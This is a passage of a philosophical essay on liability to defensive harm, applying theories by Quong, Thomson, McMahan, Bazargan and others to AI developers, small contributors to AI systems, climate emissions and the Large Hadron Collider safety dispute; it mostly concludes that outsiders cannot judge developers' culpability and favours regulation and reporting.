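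In a 2026 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, David Clark argues that Quong's account makes too few people liable. The account covers mistakes about whether somebody has a right, but not about whether anybody is in danger. Suppose a farmer has good reason to think a barn is empty and sets fire to it while a walker is asleep inside. He makes no mistake about the walker's rights, because he does not know she is there. Yet many people would say that she may use force to stop him if she wakes in time.

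Clark also objects that Quong's account excludes from liability people who wrongly believe that they are choosing the lesser evil. Suppose a bystander turns a trolley onto a workman because she believes that five people are on the main track, when in fact it is empty. She knows that the workman has a right not to be killed, but thinks that saving five lives overrides it. On Quong's account she is not liable, although she is about to kill a man without saving anyone.

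Clark's most damaging claim is that the most plausible reading of what it means to treat somebody "as if" he lacked a right supports the causal account rather than Quong's moral status account. If Clark is right, defenders of the moral status account have to explain what makes the homeowner liable without relying on the bare fact that she is about to shoot an innocent man.

### Causation

The causal account comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She held that people lack a right not to be killed if they will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even if they are blameless and not doing anything. On this account, the envious attacker, the homeowner and the falling woman are all liable. That verdict about the falling woman is hard to reach on the other accounts. Thomson also thought that this kind of justification was impersonal, so both the victim and a stranger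 could act on it.

Thomson argues that the falling woman has no right to kill you, and so has a duty not to. If the woman lands on you, Thomson concludes, she will fail in this duty and violate your right. Critics reply that falling stones also have no right to kill anyone, so by the same reasoning a stone would have duties and could violate rights, which is absurd.

Thomson's defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties, and that the falling woman, unlike a stone, is a moral agent. They can add that people sometimes fail in their duties without having any control over it. If you forget a lunch you promised to attend, you break your promise even though you did not choose to forget. The comparison is imperfect, because you could have written the lunch down, whereas the falling woman could do nothing about the wind.

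Thomson faces a harder problem with people who are in the way. If a man maliciously blocks your only escape from a fire, he seems liable to defensive harm. Thomson thinks you may not harm someone who blocks it innocently, and most people agree with her. But if a person can violate a right without exercising agency, it is hard to see why only the malicious man would be liable, since both block your escape. She needs something besides causation to distinguish them, and the obvious candidates are blame and responsibility.

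### Threats that wrong nobody

All four accounts, as their defenders usually state them, assume that a person is liable only if she threatens to wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich call this the Wrong Restriction and reject it. They would require only that she is about to act impermissibly, all things considered.

Bowen and Goodrich's main example adapts one of Derek Parfit's. Alma can use up resources or conserve them. If she uses them up, people will live slightly better over the next century, but people several centuries from now will live much worse, though their lives will still be worth living. Who exists then depends on her choice, so nobody in the poorer future could complain that she had made him worse off, because he would never have existed if she had conserved. Bowen and Goodrich assume that she ought to conserve, and argue that someone could harm her to some degree to stop her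 without wronging her.

Bowen and Goodrich test whether the justification for harming Alma is a liability justification or a lesser-evil one. Suppose you could stop Alma either by harming her or by inflicting the same harm on Bea, an uninvolved woman, which would startle Alma into stopping. You clearly ought to harm Alma rather than Bea, but a lesser-evil justification would give you no reason to prefer this. Nobody would owe Alma compensation afterwards, whereas somebody would owe it to Bea if she were harmed. These tests work well as long as Alma is doing something wrong. They will not persuade a reader who doubts that she is, and Bowen and Goodrich admit that they have little to say to such a reader.

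Bowen and Goodrich also mention a woman who chooses to cause the extinction of humanity. A developer whose system killed everyone would wrong billions of living people, so he could be liable on any of the accounts. The dispute matters because of the generations who would never be born. If liability requires a wronged victim, the loss of those generations does not help make him liable, and a defender could appeal to it only as part of a lesser-evil justification. If Bowen and Goodrich are right, that loss might ground liability by itself. They do not conclude that everyone who acts wrongly is liable to attack, because on their view impermissibility is only a necessary condition for liability, and a person is never liable to more harm than is proportionate to what he does.

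Thomson and Quong cannot easily accept this argument, since both tie liability to rights. McMahan and Frowe could accept it, though Bowen and Goodrich think the two would have to revise their theories substantially.

### The bombers and the villagers

The homeowner only thinks she is justified, but some people who threaten the innocent really are justified. McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* describes five airmen fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. By bombing a military target, they will save 100 civilians whom enemy soldiers would otherwise kill and none of whom can be saved any other way. The explosion will also hurl debris into a neutral country, where it will kill the five inhabitants of a tiny village, who have an anti-aircraft gun. Everybody knows these facts. McMahan takes the bombing to be justified as the lesser evil, since it saves 20 people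 for each one it kills, but the villagers have lost none of their rights.

Most people McMahan has asked think the villagers may shoot the plane down. He once defended this view but now thinks they probably may not, though he says his arguments are not decisive. He distinguishes between stopping the mission and killing the crew. If the villagers could jam the plane's bomb doors by remote control, he thinks they may do so, even though 100 civilians would then die. He compares this to a victim killing a murderous surgeon in self-defence, which she may do even if the surgeon would have saved two patients the next day, because preventing a rescue is less serious than killing.

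Killing the crew is different, since they also have a right to life. McMahan argues that if they had lost it, anyone could shoot them down, including a neutral stranger. Even the soldiers threatening the 100 civilians would have a liability justification for killing the crew trying to stop them. He finds this incredible and concludes that moral justification removes liability to defensive harm.

Quong and Frowe agree that justified threateners are not liable, but they disagree about what their victims may do. Quong would let a workman kill the person who is about to turn a trolley on him, at least if this did not prevent the rescue of the five. Frowe thinks that people usually have a duty to choose the lesser evil when they can do so to save others, and that if they have this duty, the workman may not stop them, even by jamming the switch.

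A familiar objection is that justified people often have to pay for the damage they do, as the injured walker must pay for the cabin window. McMahan gives two answers, using the case of a passer-by who breaks into a house and takes the owner's insulin to save a diabetic in a coma. First, compensation comes afterwards and does not stop the rescue, whereas defensive force would, and hardly anyone thinks the owner would have been justified in fighting the passer-by off. Second, he suggests that it is fairer to charge the diabetic, who gained from the break-in, than the passer-by, who only helped.

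Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, defends the villagers. He accepts that the bombing is justified but thinks the airmen are still liable, because they threaten people's rights and the villagers threaten nobody by living in their village. He points out that, on McMahan's view, the villagers keep their right to life but lose their right to defend it, although they have done nothing to lose either. He also argues that the airmen could still fight back because their mission is so important, and he sees no moral difference between killing the villagers intentionally and killing them as a side effect.

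Steinhoff is right that McMahan's position is hard on the villagers, who are asked to die for strangers without resisting. But Steinhoff can explain their complaint without holding that the airmen are liable to everyone. The simplest way to accommodate both intuitions is to say that only the victims are permitted to use defensive force against the airmen. This is roughly Quong's view, although McMahan has come to doubt such permissions and it is hard to set limits to them. Bowen and Goodrich explain more neatly that the airmen are not liable because they act permissibly and so do not meet a necessary condition of liability.

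This dispute matters only for developers whose work really is justified. The airmen know that the bombing is necessary and how many people it will save and kill. People who build advanced AI to reduce its dangers know nothing comparable, so they may be closer to the homeowner than to the airmen.

### Four types of developer

The table gives the verdicts of these accounts for four types of developer. It assumes that a system is about to kill many people who have not lost any rights, and that harming its developer to some degree would prevent this. Without that assumption, the developer would not be liable to defensive harm on any of these accounts, for the same reason that a careful driver is not liable before her car skids. "Liable" means liable to some harm, which might be much less than death.

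| Developer | Responsibility account | Culpability account | Moral status account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied the evidence and thinks the risk negligible | Probably liable | Not liable if he studied it honestly and carefully | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Thinks the risk serious but believes that taking part reduces it | Liable if he is wrong, not liable if he is right | Not liable if his belief is reasonable | Probably not liable | Liable if he is wrong, left open if he is right |
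| Thinks the risk serious and proceeds for gain | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Has not looked | Left open | Liable if he ought to have looked | Left open | Liable |

The developer who has studied the evidence is like the farmer with the barn. He is mistaken about the danger, not about anyone's rights, so the moral status account seems to clear him. Quong could make him liable only by arguing that the public has a right against even the small risk he thought he was taking. Bazargan's minimally responsible threateners include people who justifiably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm, which suggests that the developer is liable on the responsibility account. If nothing in his evidence had indicated any danger, he would be more like the man whose phone a villain has rigged, and that account would not suggest he was liable. On the culpability account,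 his liability depends on how he studied the evidence, because someone who read only what suited him might be as blameworthy as someone who knew the risk.

To say that a developer who joins in to make things safer "is right" can mean several things. He may be right that, before anyone knew the outcome, his taking part lowered the chance of disaster. But if his system then kills a million people who would otherwise have lived, his work was not justified given all the facts, and McMahan's exemption does not protect him. If a more careless rival would certainly have killed the same million and others besides, his work was justified, and he is not liable on the responsibility account. Steinhoff would presumably still hold him liable, since he infringes the rights of innocent people. Thomson's theory does not settle the matter because, as McMahan notes, she permits defence against violations of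 rights but does not discuss justified infringements.

Clark's objection about lesser evils matters most for this developer, who may agree that everyone has a right not to be put in danger but think he is overriding it for their sake. On Quong's account he is then not liable however badly he has misjudged, like the bystander who turns the trolley away from an empty track. This seems too lenient, which is particularly troubling because most people who do dangerous things for good reasons would describe themselves in much this way. Quong might reply that a developer who gambles with strangers' lives on his own judgement does treat them as if they had no say. But that would change the account, because the homeowner was wrong about whether the visitor had a right, and this developer makes no such error.

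All the accounts agree that someone who thinks the risk serious and proceeds for gain is liable. He knows what he is doing and has no excuse. He also satisfies Quong's condition, since risking other people's lives for profit could be permissible only if they had no right against it. Whether he is liable to more harm than the other developers depends on Quong's dispute about Dave and Eric. He is liable to more if blame raises the limit on defensive harm, but if Quong is right, that limit depends on the rights he threatens.

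The oddest result concerns a developer who has not checked whether his work is dangerous. One of Otsuka's conditions for responsibility is that a person should be aware that what he is doing is dangerous. Read strictly, this lets a developer escape responsibility by keeping himself ignorant. A defender of the responsibility account could say that he is responsible because he earlier decided not to look, knowing that there might be something to find. That is plausible, but it adds to the condition, and it would not cover someone to whom the question had never occurred. Ferzan's account does better here, since it is easy to blame a person for not checking whether his work might kill people. Quong's account could go either way. The developer's mistake about the danger does not count, but his failure to check may itself show how little he thinks he owes to others.

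The causal account makes all four liable in much the same way, except the one who turns out to be justified. It is simple to apply but hard to accept for catastrophes, where we care a great deal about who knew what. It is also hard to say whose act will kill when many people have built a system that acts without instructions from any of them, and harder still when employees and suppliers are included.

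### What developers have said about the risk

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026 public discussion had turned to how fast companies should go, as the titles of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and of Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggest. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same.

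In September 2026, NDTV reported that a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Not everyone in the industry agrees about what to do. That month, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had held back a model over safety and security concerns.

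These statements don't establish that the people who signed them are culpable. Someone who says that his industry might kill everyone, and keeps working in it, may think the risk serious and proceed for gain. But his statement is equally consistent with thinking that taking part makes things safer, in which case he may be blameless on the culpability account. We can't tell from a signature which reason a developer has, or whether it is a good one.

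An admission counts for more on the responsibility account, where the speaker's awareness of the danger matters, but the 2023 sentence is about AI in general. A person can believe that AI as a whole poses a risk of extinction and also believe, perhaps correctly, that the system he is building this year poses none, just as a car manufacturer can support a campaign against road deaths without admitting that her own cars are faulty.

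Public warnings can also be insincere. A company may exaggerate the power of its products to impress investors, or to promote regulation that its smaller rivals cannot afford. That would be a reason to criticise the company, but its warnings would not show that it believed itself dangerous, and so would not make it culpable for a threat in the way they seemed to. Conversely, a company that says nothing may have alarming evidence in its files. It would be strange if the silent company were less liable than the candid one, and fewer people would give warnings if they thought that doing so exposed them to attack.

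A developer does not bring an attack on himself by warning the world that he may destroy it. Philosophers discuss a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at a stranger and shouts that it is time to die. Some think she is liable to defensive harm even though she threatens no one, because she has culpably led her victim to believe that he must fight for his life. Clark holds that she is not liable but has lost the rights that usually go with not being liable, such as the right to complain or to claim compensation. Neither view extends to the developer's warning. The prankster's victim has only a moment to choose between killing and apparently dying, while someone who reads an open letter has no reason to believe that anyone is about to kill him or that hurting the signatory would save him. Most such warnings ask governments and companies to act.

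To judge whether a particular developer was culpable, we would need to know what he had been told about his own system, what safeguards he rejected and why, and whether he would have stopped if that had been safer. Courts and regulators can demand documents and question witnesses, and the developer can answer them. A stranger who has read only the developer's public statements cannot investigate in this way or hear his answers, and so, on the culpability account, cannot tell whether the developer is liable to any harm.

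## Many helpers fill a bath: small contributions to a shared threat

Hundreds of people may work on a single advanced AI system, and many more pay for it, supply its parts or use it. Nearly all of them could truthfully say that the system would exist without them. Philosophers examine this excuse with a case called Bathtub, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A villain wants to drown a woman in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who will help. He holds her down while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, though 100 litres are enough to kill her.

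### A litre each

Each helper supplies 1/110 of the water, or about 0.9 per cent, and makes no difference to whether the woman dies, since the bath would still hold 109 litres without him. Yet many people think she may kill at least one helper if she cannot escape otherwise. Taking away one litre would not save her, so we have to imagine that killing a helper would save her in some other way, perhaps by making the others panic and run.

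A helper might argue that his share of the harm is only one death divided by 110. If death counts as 100 units of harm, his share is about 0.9 units, perhaps a bruise. But then the villain could protect his helpers by hiring more of them. If 1,100 people each poured a tenth of a litre, each share would fall to 0.09 units, although the woman would still drown and each helper would still have taken money to help kill her. Bazargan's formula for partial liability does not require this division, since responsibility need not be divided among those who share it. Two people who plan and carry out a murder together are each fully responsible for it.

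If a helper could escape all liability because he made no difference, so could all 110 helpers, although together they supplied all the water that killed her.

A helper's knowledge seems to matter more than how much he pours. A helper who knows what the water is for is liable on all the main accounts, because he is responsible and to blame, treats the woman as if she had no right to her life, and helps to cause her death. Suppose instead that the villain tells one helper the bath is for a dog, and the helper empties his jug down a pipe from the next room. His litre does as much as anyone else's, but he resembles the caller whose phone a villain has rigged. Few people would think he has lost his right to life unless they accept the causal account.

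Helpers may also differ in their intentions. One may want the woman dead, while another wants only the $20 and would be glad if she got away. The first is a worse man, but the second can hardly complain if she defends herself against him, because he knowingly agreed to help drown her.

### Civilians in an unjust war

Philosophers have argued about small contributions mostly in connection with war. On McMahan's view, soldiers lose their right to life by contributing to an unjust war. But civilians contribute too, by voting for the war, making weapons or writing propaganda. To avoid the conclusion that enemy soldiers may kill these civilians, McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that most of them contribute too little or too remotely to be liable. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) report in *Causal Contribution in War* that McMahan says this even of the army medic who helps a wounded soldier to go on fighting.

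Fabre holds that each contribution must reach a threshold of causal significance by itself. In her view, tightening screws on tank engines or testing how well desert uniforms absorb sweat falls below it. Driving a truckload of munitions or protective clothing to an armoured division might be above it. She does not think it matters whether a civilian supplies the army with weapons or with food and medicine.

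Frowe rejects the threshold and appeals to cases in which a victim may kill someone who has contributed very little. She thinks many civilians on the unjust side have lost their right not to be killed. In her view, they are protected because attackers cannot identify them or cannot reach them without killing innocent people.

Frowe also denies that contributors escape liability because they are further removed from the killing. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from her, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy shoots them at a victim who can save herself only by killing one of the two women. It seems that she may do so. Adil Haque would answer that the women are liable only if they are in some sense working together with Andy. Others say that it is easier to justify enabling a killing than committing one. If a gunman will kill you unless you give him the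 code to the safe where he keeps his gun, you may have more excuse for giving it to him than for shooting an innocent person on his orders. This difference matters for a supplier who acts under a threat, but much less for one who sells for profit and has no justification.

Lazar argues that no threshold for liability will separate soldiers from civilians. Bazargan (2013) sets out the problem in *Complicitous Liability in War*. Many soldiers work in support roles and never see combat, and many of those who do see it achieve nothing. From interviews with soldiers, the American general S.L.A. Marshall concluded that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied riflemen in the Second World War who could have fired at an exposed enemy did so. Critics have attacked his methods, though other writers defend his general findings. A threshold low enough to include soldiers who never fire also includes a great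 many civilians. A threshold high enough to protect civilians also protects many soldiers, and since an army cannot pick out the effective ones, it could hardly ever fight justly. Bazargan describes this as a choice between total war and a version of pacifism.

### The sleeping lookout

Bazargan tries to escape the dilemma by basing liability partly on group membership. He describes a gang that plans to rob a bank and kill the witnesses. One member has agreed to be the lookout, but the gang would have gone ahead without her, and she falls asleep at her post. A stranger who has overheard the plan can stop the murders only by shooting her. Bazargan thinks this is permissible even though the lookout has contributed nothing, and he notes that English and American criminal law can also hold such an accomplice liable for murder.

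He explains this through what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to act in a role whose function is to contribute to something people do together. The lookout made it her function to help with the robbery, so she shares authorship of what the others foreseeably do to carry it out, even if she doesn't care whether it succeeds. A soldier who wants only his pay still takes part in the war, and by the same reasoning the helper who wants only his $20 takes part in the drowning.

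Bazargan measures a person's share by how much her role is supposed to contribute, regardless of how much it actually contributes. A rifleman's role is to do a great deal of damage, even if he never fires. A taxpayer's role can make at most a marginal difference to the war, so he thinks taxpayers are not liable to be killed. He also exempts combatants who take part under duress.

McMahan has suggested to Bazargan that the lookout might be liable simply because she is culpable. Bazargan replies that we could then kill a failed murderer to stop an unrelated murder on the other side of the world, which seems strange. His own account avoids this, but it depends heavily on how we describe roles. He allows that projects sit inside larger ones, so the squad is part of the army, and the army is perhaps part of a project that includes all citizens. If so, taxpayers belong to the project after all,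 and only their small role protects them from liability. His theory therefore still needs a threshold, although one for the size of a person's role instead of its effects.

### Whether causes come in degrees

Fabre's threshold makes sense only if one cause can contribute more than another. Beebee and Kaiserman suspect that writers on war have used "causal contribution" to mean whatever gives the verdicts they already wanted, and they propose a measure. On their view, several events cause an effect together if they are jointly enough to bring it about in the circumstances and none of them is superfluous. An event contributes more the closer it comes to being enough by itself:

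degree of contribution = P(effect, given this cause) ÷ the sum of P(effect, given each cause) over all the causes

Each probability is also conditional on the background circumstances. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of the crash was 0.9 given his drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18.

In Bathtub any 100 of the 110 litres are enough, so about 47 trillion different groups of 100 helpers could each have supplied just enough water. The helpers in a group are all alike, so each contributes equally, and no one's share can exceed 1/100. On this measure, then, the helpers do contribute, and the villain cannot shrink their shares by hiring more people to pour surplus litres, but the shares are still tiny.

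The measure also gives awkward results for Fabre's examples. If anyone could have tightened the screw on the tank and inspectors would have caught the fault, the worker who tightened it contributed very little. If only one specialist could have done it, and he happened to notice the loose screw at the last moment, he may have contributed a great deal. Likewise, a munitions driver with many colleagues ready to replace him contributes less than one who got through against the odds. We can therefore learn little about the size of a person's contribution from his job.

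Beebee and Kaiserman do not say whether the size of a person's contribution matters to liability. Tadros argues that it does not, even if it matters whether the person contributed at all. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, argues that causes do not contribute in degrees. Her example is a dish made with black beans and coriander. The beans are the larger ingredient, but any other beans would do, whereas nothing can replace the coriander. She concludes that causes have no degrees because she thinks there is no principled way to decide which ingredient contributes more. Beebee and Kaiserman reply that there may be two kinds of degree. That seems right, but it means that when the two conflict there may be no answer to who is more responsible.

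### Rifles without bullets

Suppose the 110 helpers queue, and the last ten pour their litres into a bath that is already deep enough. They add nothing to the danger, but it would be odd if they kept their right to life because of their places in the queue. Christie makes a similar point in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* with a firing squad. Six riflemen are about to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war. Only two of the rifles have real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and if he harms any one of the riflemen, the others will panic and he can escape.

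If only people who help cause a threat are liable, four of the riflemen count as bystanders. A prisoner who knew which two rifles were loaded would then have to kill one of the men holding them, even if he could save himself by merely wounding one of the other four. If he could hit only those four, he would have to let himself be shot. Christie finds these results unacceptable and rejects the causal requirement.

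Its defenders can say that all six men gambled, as the careful driver did, and that four were lucky. Christie answers that a casino gambler knows what counts as losing. Here, whether the man with the bullet should be the one who loses his rights is the point in dispute. One could equally say that each man gambled on not becoming the prisoner's only target. Another reply is that the four are not liable but deserve harm. Christie objects that a culpable attacker's guilt would then count twice, towards both his liability and his desert.

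His argument is persuasive about people who are trying to kill somebody. But he admits that he gives no account of where liability would stop without the causal requirement, and some limit is needed. Beebee and Kaiserman imagine a man who carelessly drops a cigarette and starts a forest fire, which goes out before it hurts anyone. Later, lightning starts another fire. A person fleeing the second fire may not use the man as a shield, however careless he was. Bazargan's theory could set a limit, since the riflemen are doing a job together and the man with the cigarette has nothing to do with the lightning. It would even cover riflemen who knew that their guns had no bullets and so could not be trying to kill.

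### Who contributes to an AI system

Most of these cases involve people who take part in a plan to kill. People who work for AI companies, or do business with them, normally do not, and this difference matters more than the size of their contributions. Let us assume again that a system really is about to kill many innocent people. Bazargan holds participants accountable for what others foreseeably do to further the group's aims. The villain's aim is to drown the woman, whereas an AI company presumably wants to avoid a disaster. Still, a company might foreseeably do something very dangerous in pursuing its aims, such as releasing a system that has failed its safety tests. An engineer who knows the results and works on the release anyway is fairly close to the helper with his jug, but a colleague who maintains the payroll software is not.

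Even the first engineer may be liable to only a little harm. On Beebee and Kaiserman's measure, his contribution depends partly on whether colleagues would have done the same work. They also describe an influential cabinet minister whose vote for an unjust war makes the others more likely to vote for it. For the same reason, a chief scientist whose approval settles the doubts of everyone below her might contribute more than the engineer. But how much a person contributed to a threat doesn't determine how far harming her would reduce it, because she may have done a great deal to build a system that she can no longer stop.

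Safety researchers are harder to classify. If a researcher's work lets her company release a system it would otherwise have held back, she contributes to what the system does, much as the medic contributes to what his patient does next. If her work makes a disaster less likely, she is more like someone who scoops water out of the bath. She may do both and not know which effect is larger. On Bazargan's account, it counts in her favour that the function of her job is to prevent the harm. This would count for less if her employer kept her on mainly to reassure the public.

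Investors and chip suppliers are further from the system, but Annabel and Annika are also some way from the bow. The usual difference is that investors and suppliers know much less than these two women do. A chip maker may sell the same product to weather forecasters and AI companies, and a woman whose pension fund holds technology shares may not know that she has invested in AI. An investor who sees the failed test results and pays for the release anyway is in a worse position, as is a supplier who builds special equipment for a customer he knows to be reckless. Sartorio's puzzle applies here too. If only one firm can make a certain chip, the chip is like the coriander, while the engineers' work may be a larger ingredient that other engineers could have supplied.

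A hospital may rent storage from a cloud company that also serves an AI developer, and a student may pay a monthly fee for a chatbot. Both are like Bazargan's taxpayers, since any one customer can be expected to add very little to the risk. Few customers have reason to think a particular system is dangerous, and some use AI because an employer requires it. If the threshold for liability were low enough to make these customers liable to violence, a large part of humanity would be liable too.

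### Dividing the harm

On Bazargan's formula, even a tiny share of the responsibility for a catastrophe could come to more than one death. But the same arithmetic applies to climate change. The philosopher John Nolt published an estimate in 2011 of the harm done by one average American's greenhouse gas emissions. As the Grantham Centre's *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* explains, he wanted to answer people who say that their own emissions make no difference, which is also the helper's excuse. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, gives the calculation. Nolt supposed that two billion people would suffer or die over the next thousand years, and put an average American's share of the responsibility at one part in two billion:

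2,000,000,000 × 1/2,000,000,000 = 1 person

Other estimates are lower. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively calculates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. The Daily Star's *3 Americans create enough emissions to kill one* reports a study's estimate of one early death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted beyond the 2020 rate. That is the amount 3.5 Americans emit in their lifetimes, so the estimate comes to 0.29 deaths per American, compared with 0.04 per Brazilian. IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person* cautions against concluding that each American will kill a third of a person.

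If dividing the harm by the number of contributors showed who was liable to be killed, Nolt's figure would make the average American liable. Nobody believes this, and it would be strange if the right to life of more than 300 million people depended on whether Nolt's calculation or Broome's was correct. We also can't explain our disbelief just by saying that harming one person would achieve nothing, because an early death would prevent some of a person's later emissions and she would still not be liable to be killed.

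The same result follows for AI with invented figures. If there were a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill eight billion people, and 800 million people used it, there would be 800 million expected deaths, or one for each user, including a schoolgirl who asks a chatbot to check her spelling.

The division also ranks people in the wrong order. It makes Nolt's American responsible for a whole death and each helper at the bath responsible for 1/110 of one, yet we judge the helper far more harshly. He knowingly joins a plan to drown someone and could refuse at the cost of $20. The American heats her house and drives to work, and she could not stop emitting without giving up most of ordinary life. Kawall thinks a two-billionth share in two billion deaths is less serious than responsibility for one death.

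### What small contributors owe

Dividing the harm among contributors is a better guide to who should pay than to who may be attacked. A carbon tax charges people by the tonne, without proof that a particular driver intended a flood or made a difference to one. Similarly, users and investors who know of no particular danger could still be liable to bear modest burdens for making AI safer, such as a levy on computing that funds inspections. Users might have to accept higher prices or slower service, and investors lower returns while a regulator delays a release.

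People with more knowledge, or more control over the system, may have more demanding duties. A chip supplier might have to keep records of its customers and turn some of them away. An engineer might have to refuse to work on a release that skips the required tests, even if refusing would set back his career somewhat and someone else would take his place.

People who discover a danger may also have to speak out. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which a man is drowning in a river and a woman on the bank could easily save him, but she does not want to get her shoes wet. He can now save himself only by knocking her into the water, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Nobody could have required her to give up a finger to rescue him, but some philosophers think she is now liable to lose it because she refused to help when she could have done so easily. Haque disagrees, and would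 limit her liability to what she originally had to bear to save him.

Similarly, an engineer who finds that a safeguard has failed can often report it with little sacrifice. If she stays silent until the failure becomes dangerous, the first view implies that she may have to sacrifice much more than reporting would have required, perhaps by testifying in public and losing her job. On Haque's view, she need not sacrifice any more than she had to at the start. The duty to act also seems heavier for people who could stop the danger with an order. Christie describes a senior officer who says nothing while a junior wrongfully executes a prisoner, although he could order the junior to stop. A manager who can halt a release is in a similar position.

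Ordinary customers have no such power. A customer who cancels her subscription will probably change nothing, just as a helper who puts down his jug still leaves 109 litres in the bath. The woman survives only if at least eleven helpers refuse, because 100 litres is enough to drown her. No helper can save her alone, so each has a reason to support a rule that binds them all. Customers of AI companies have a similar reason to support regulation and to accept their part of its cost.

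## The Large Hadron Collider: proportion when a disaster is very unlikely and very large

The verdicts on drivers, homeowners and helpers at the bath depend on a real threat, so we have mostly assumed that somebody is about to die. In 2008 two men went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which almost certainly threatened nobody but, if they were right, might destroy the Earth. The collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, drives beams of subatomic particles around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to study the basic constituents of matter. The case is a good test for theories of defensive harm because even a tiny chance of killing everyone can mean more expected deaths than a large number of murders.

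### The lawsuit

Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* identified the plaintiffs as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn the planet into more of itself. They also feared that the collisions could create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole, that set off a runaway reaction.

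Wagner and Sancho relied on an American law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American role in the project was too small to count as a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 per cent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Because the law did not apply, she had no jurisdiction and did not rule on whether the collider was dangerous. She remarked that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but quoted a Supreme Court ruling that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

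Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010. The Ninth Circuit decided *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) on standing, the right to bring a case at all. A plaintiff needs a credible threat of harm, and the judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. They added that the American government did not control the collider, so its failure to write an environmental report could not have caused the injury Wagner feared. CERN did control the collider but was not a party to the case, because nobody had properly served it with the papers, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would have had no effect on the collider.

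These legal requirements resemble two moral ones. A defender needs good evidence of a threat, and on McMahan's view nobody is liable to harm that would achieve nothing. But losing in court does not make violence a last resort. The critics had sued in a country that could not stop the collider, and they could still have tried to persuade the twenty European governments with the power to stop it.

### CERN's safety review

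According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), assurances that physicists gave in 1999 about the collider's safety turned out to be substantially mistaken, and CERN's 2003 safety study then relied on the theory that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. Physicists expect this process but have never directly observed it. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), later work by the physicist William Unruh weakened the 2003 argument, and questions from the media and the public led CERN to set up a new group in 2007.

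*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues 2008) bases its argument mainly on cosmic rays, which are particles from space that strike the Earth, some with far more energy than the collider can produce. More than 3 × 10²² particles with at least the collider's energy have struck the Earth since it formed, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the collider's whole working life. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion such programmes and still exists.

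The comparison with cosmic rays has a weakness. Anything a cosmic ray creates flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas something created in a head-on collision might stay behind. The reviewers reply that microscopic black holes should decay almost at once. If they were stable and electrically charged, those that cosmic rays create would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun and accumulated there by the billion, without any visible effect. If they were stable and neutral, they would at least have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still observe such stars. Strangelets might form in collisions that reach temperatures above a trillion degrees, but Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of this to that of an ice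 cube forming in a furnace. They find "no basis for any concerns" but give no probability of disaster.

The reviewers were not outsiders, and CERN did not present them as independent, as it had its 2003 panel. *The Black Hole Case* counts all five as CERN theorists, although the review itself lists one of them at an institute in Moscow. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Ellis later told a magazine that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". It adds, correctly, that none of this means the collider was dangerous. A reviewer who is sure of the answer beforehand may still be right, but is less likely to notice a mistake.

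### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider how much such mistakes matter. When experts say that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, they are giving its probability on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that we need is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

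where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts P(X|A) at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of error.

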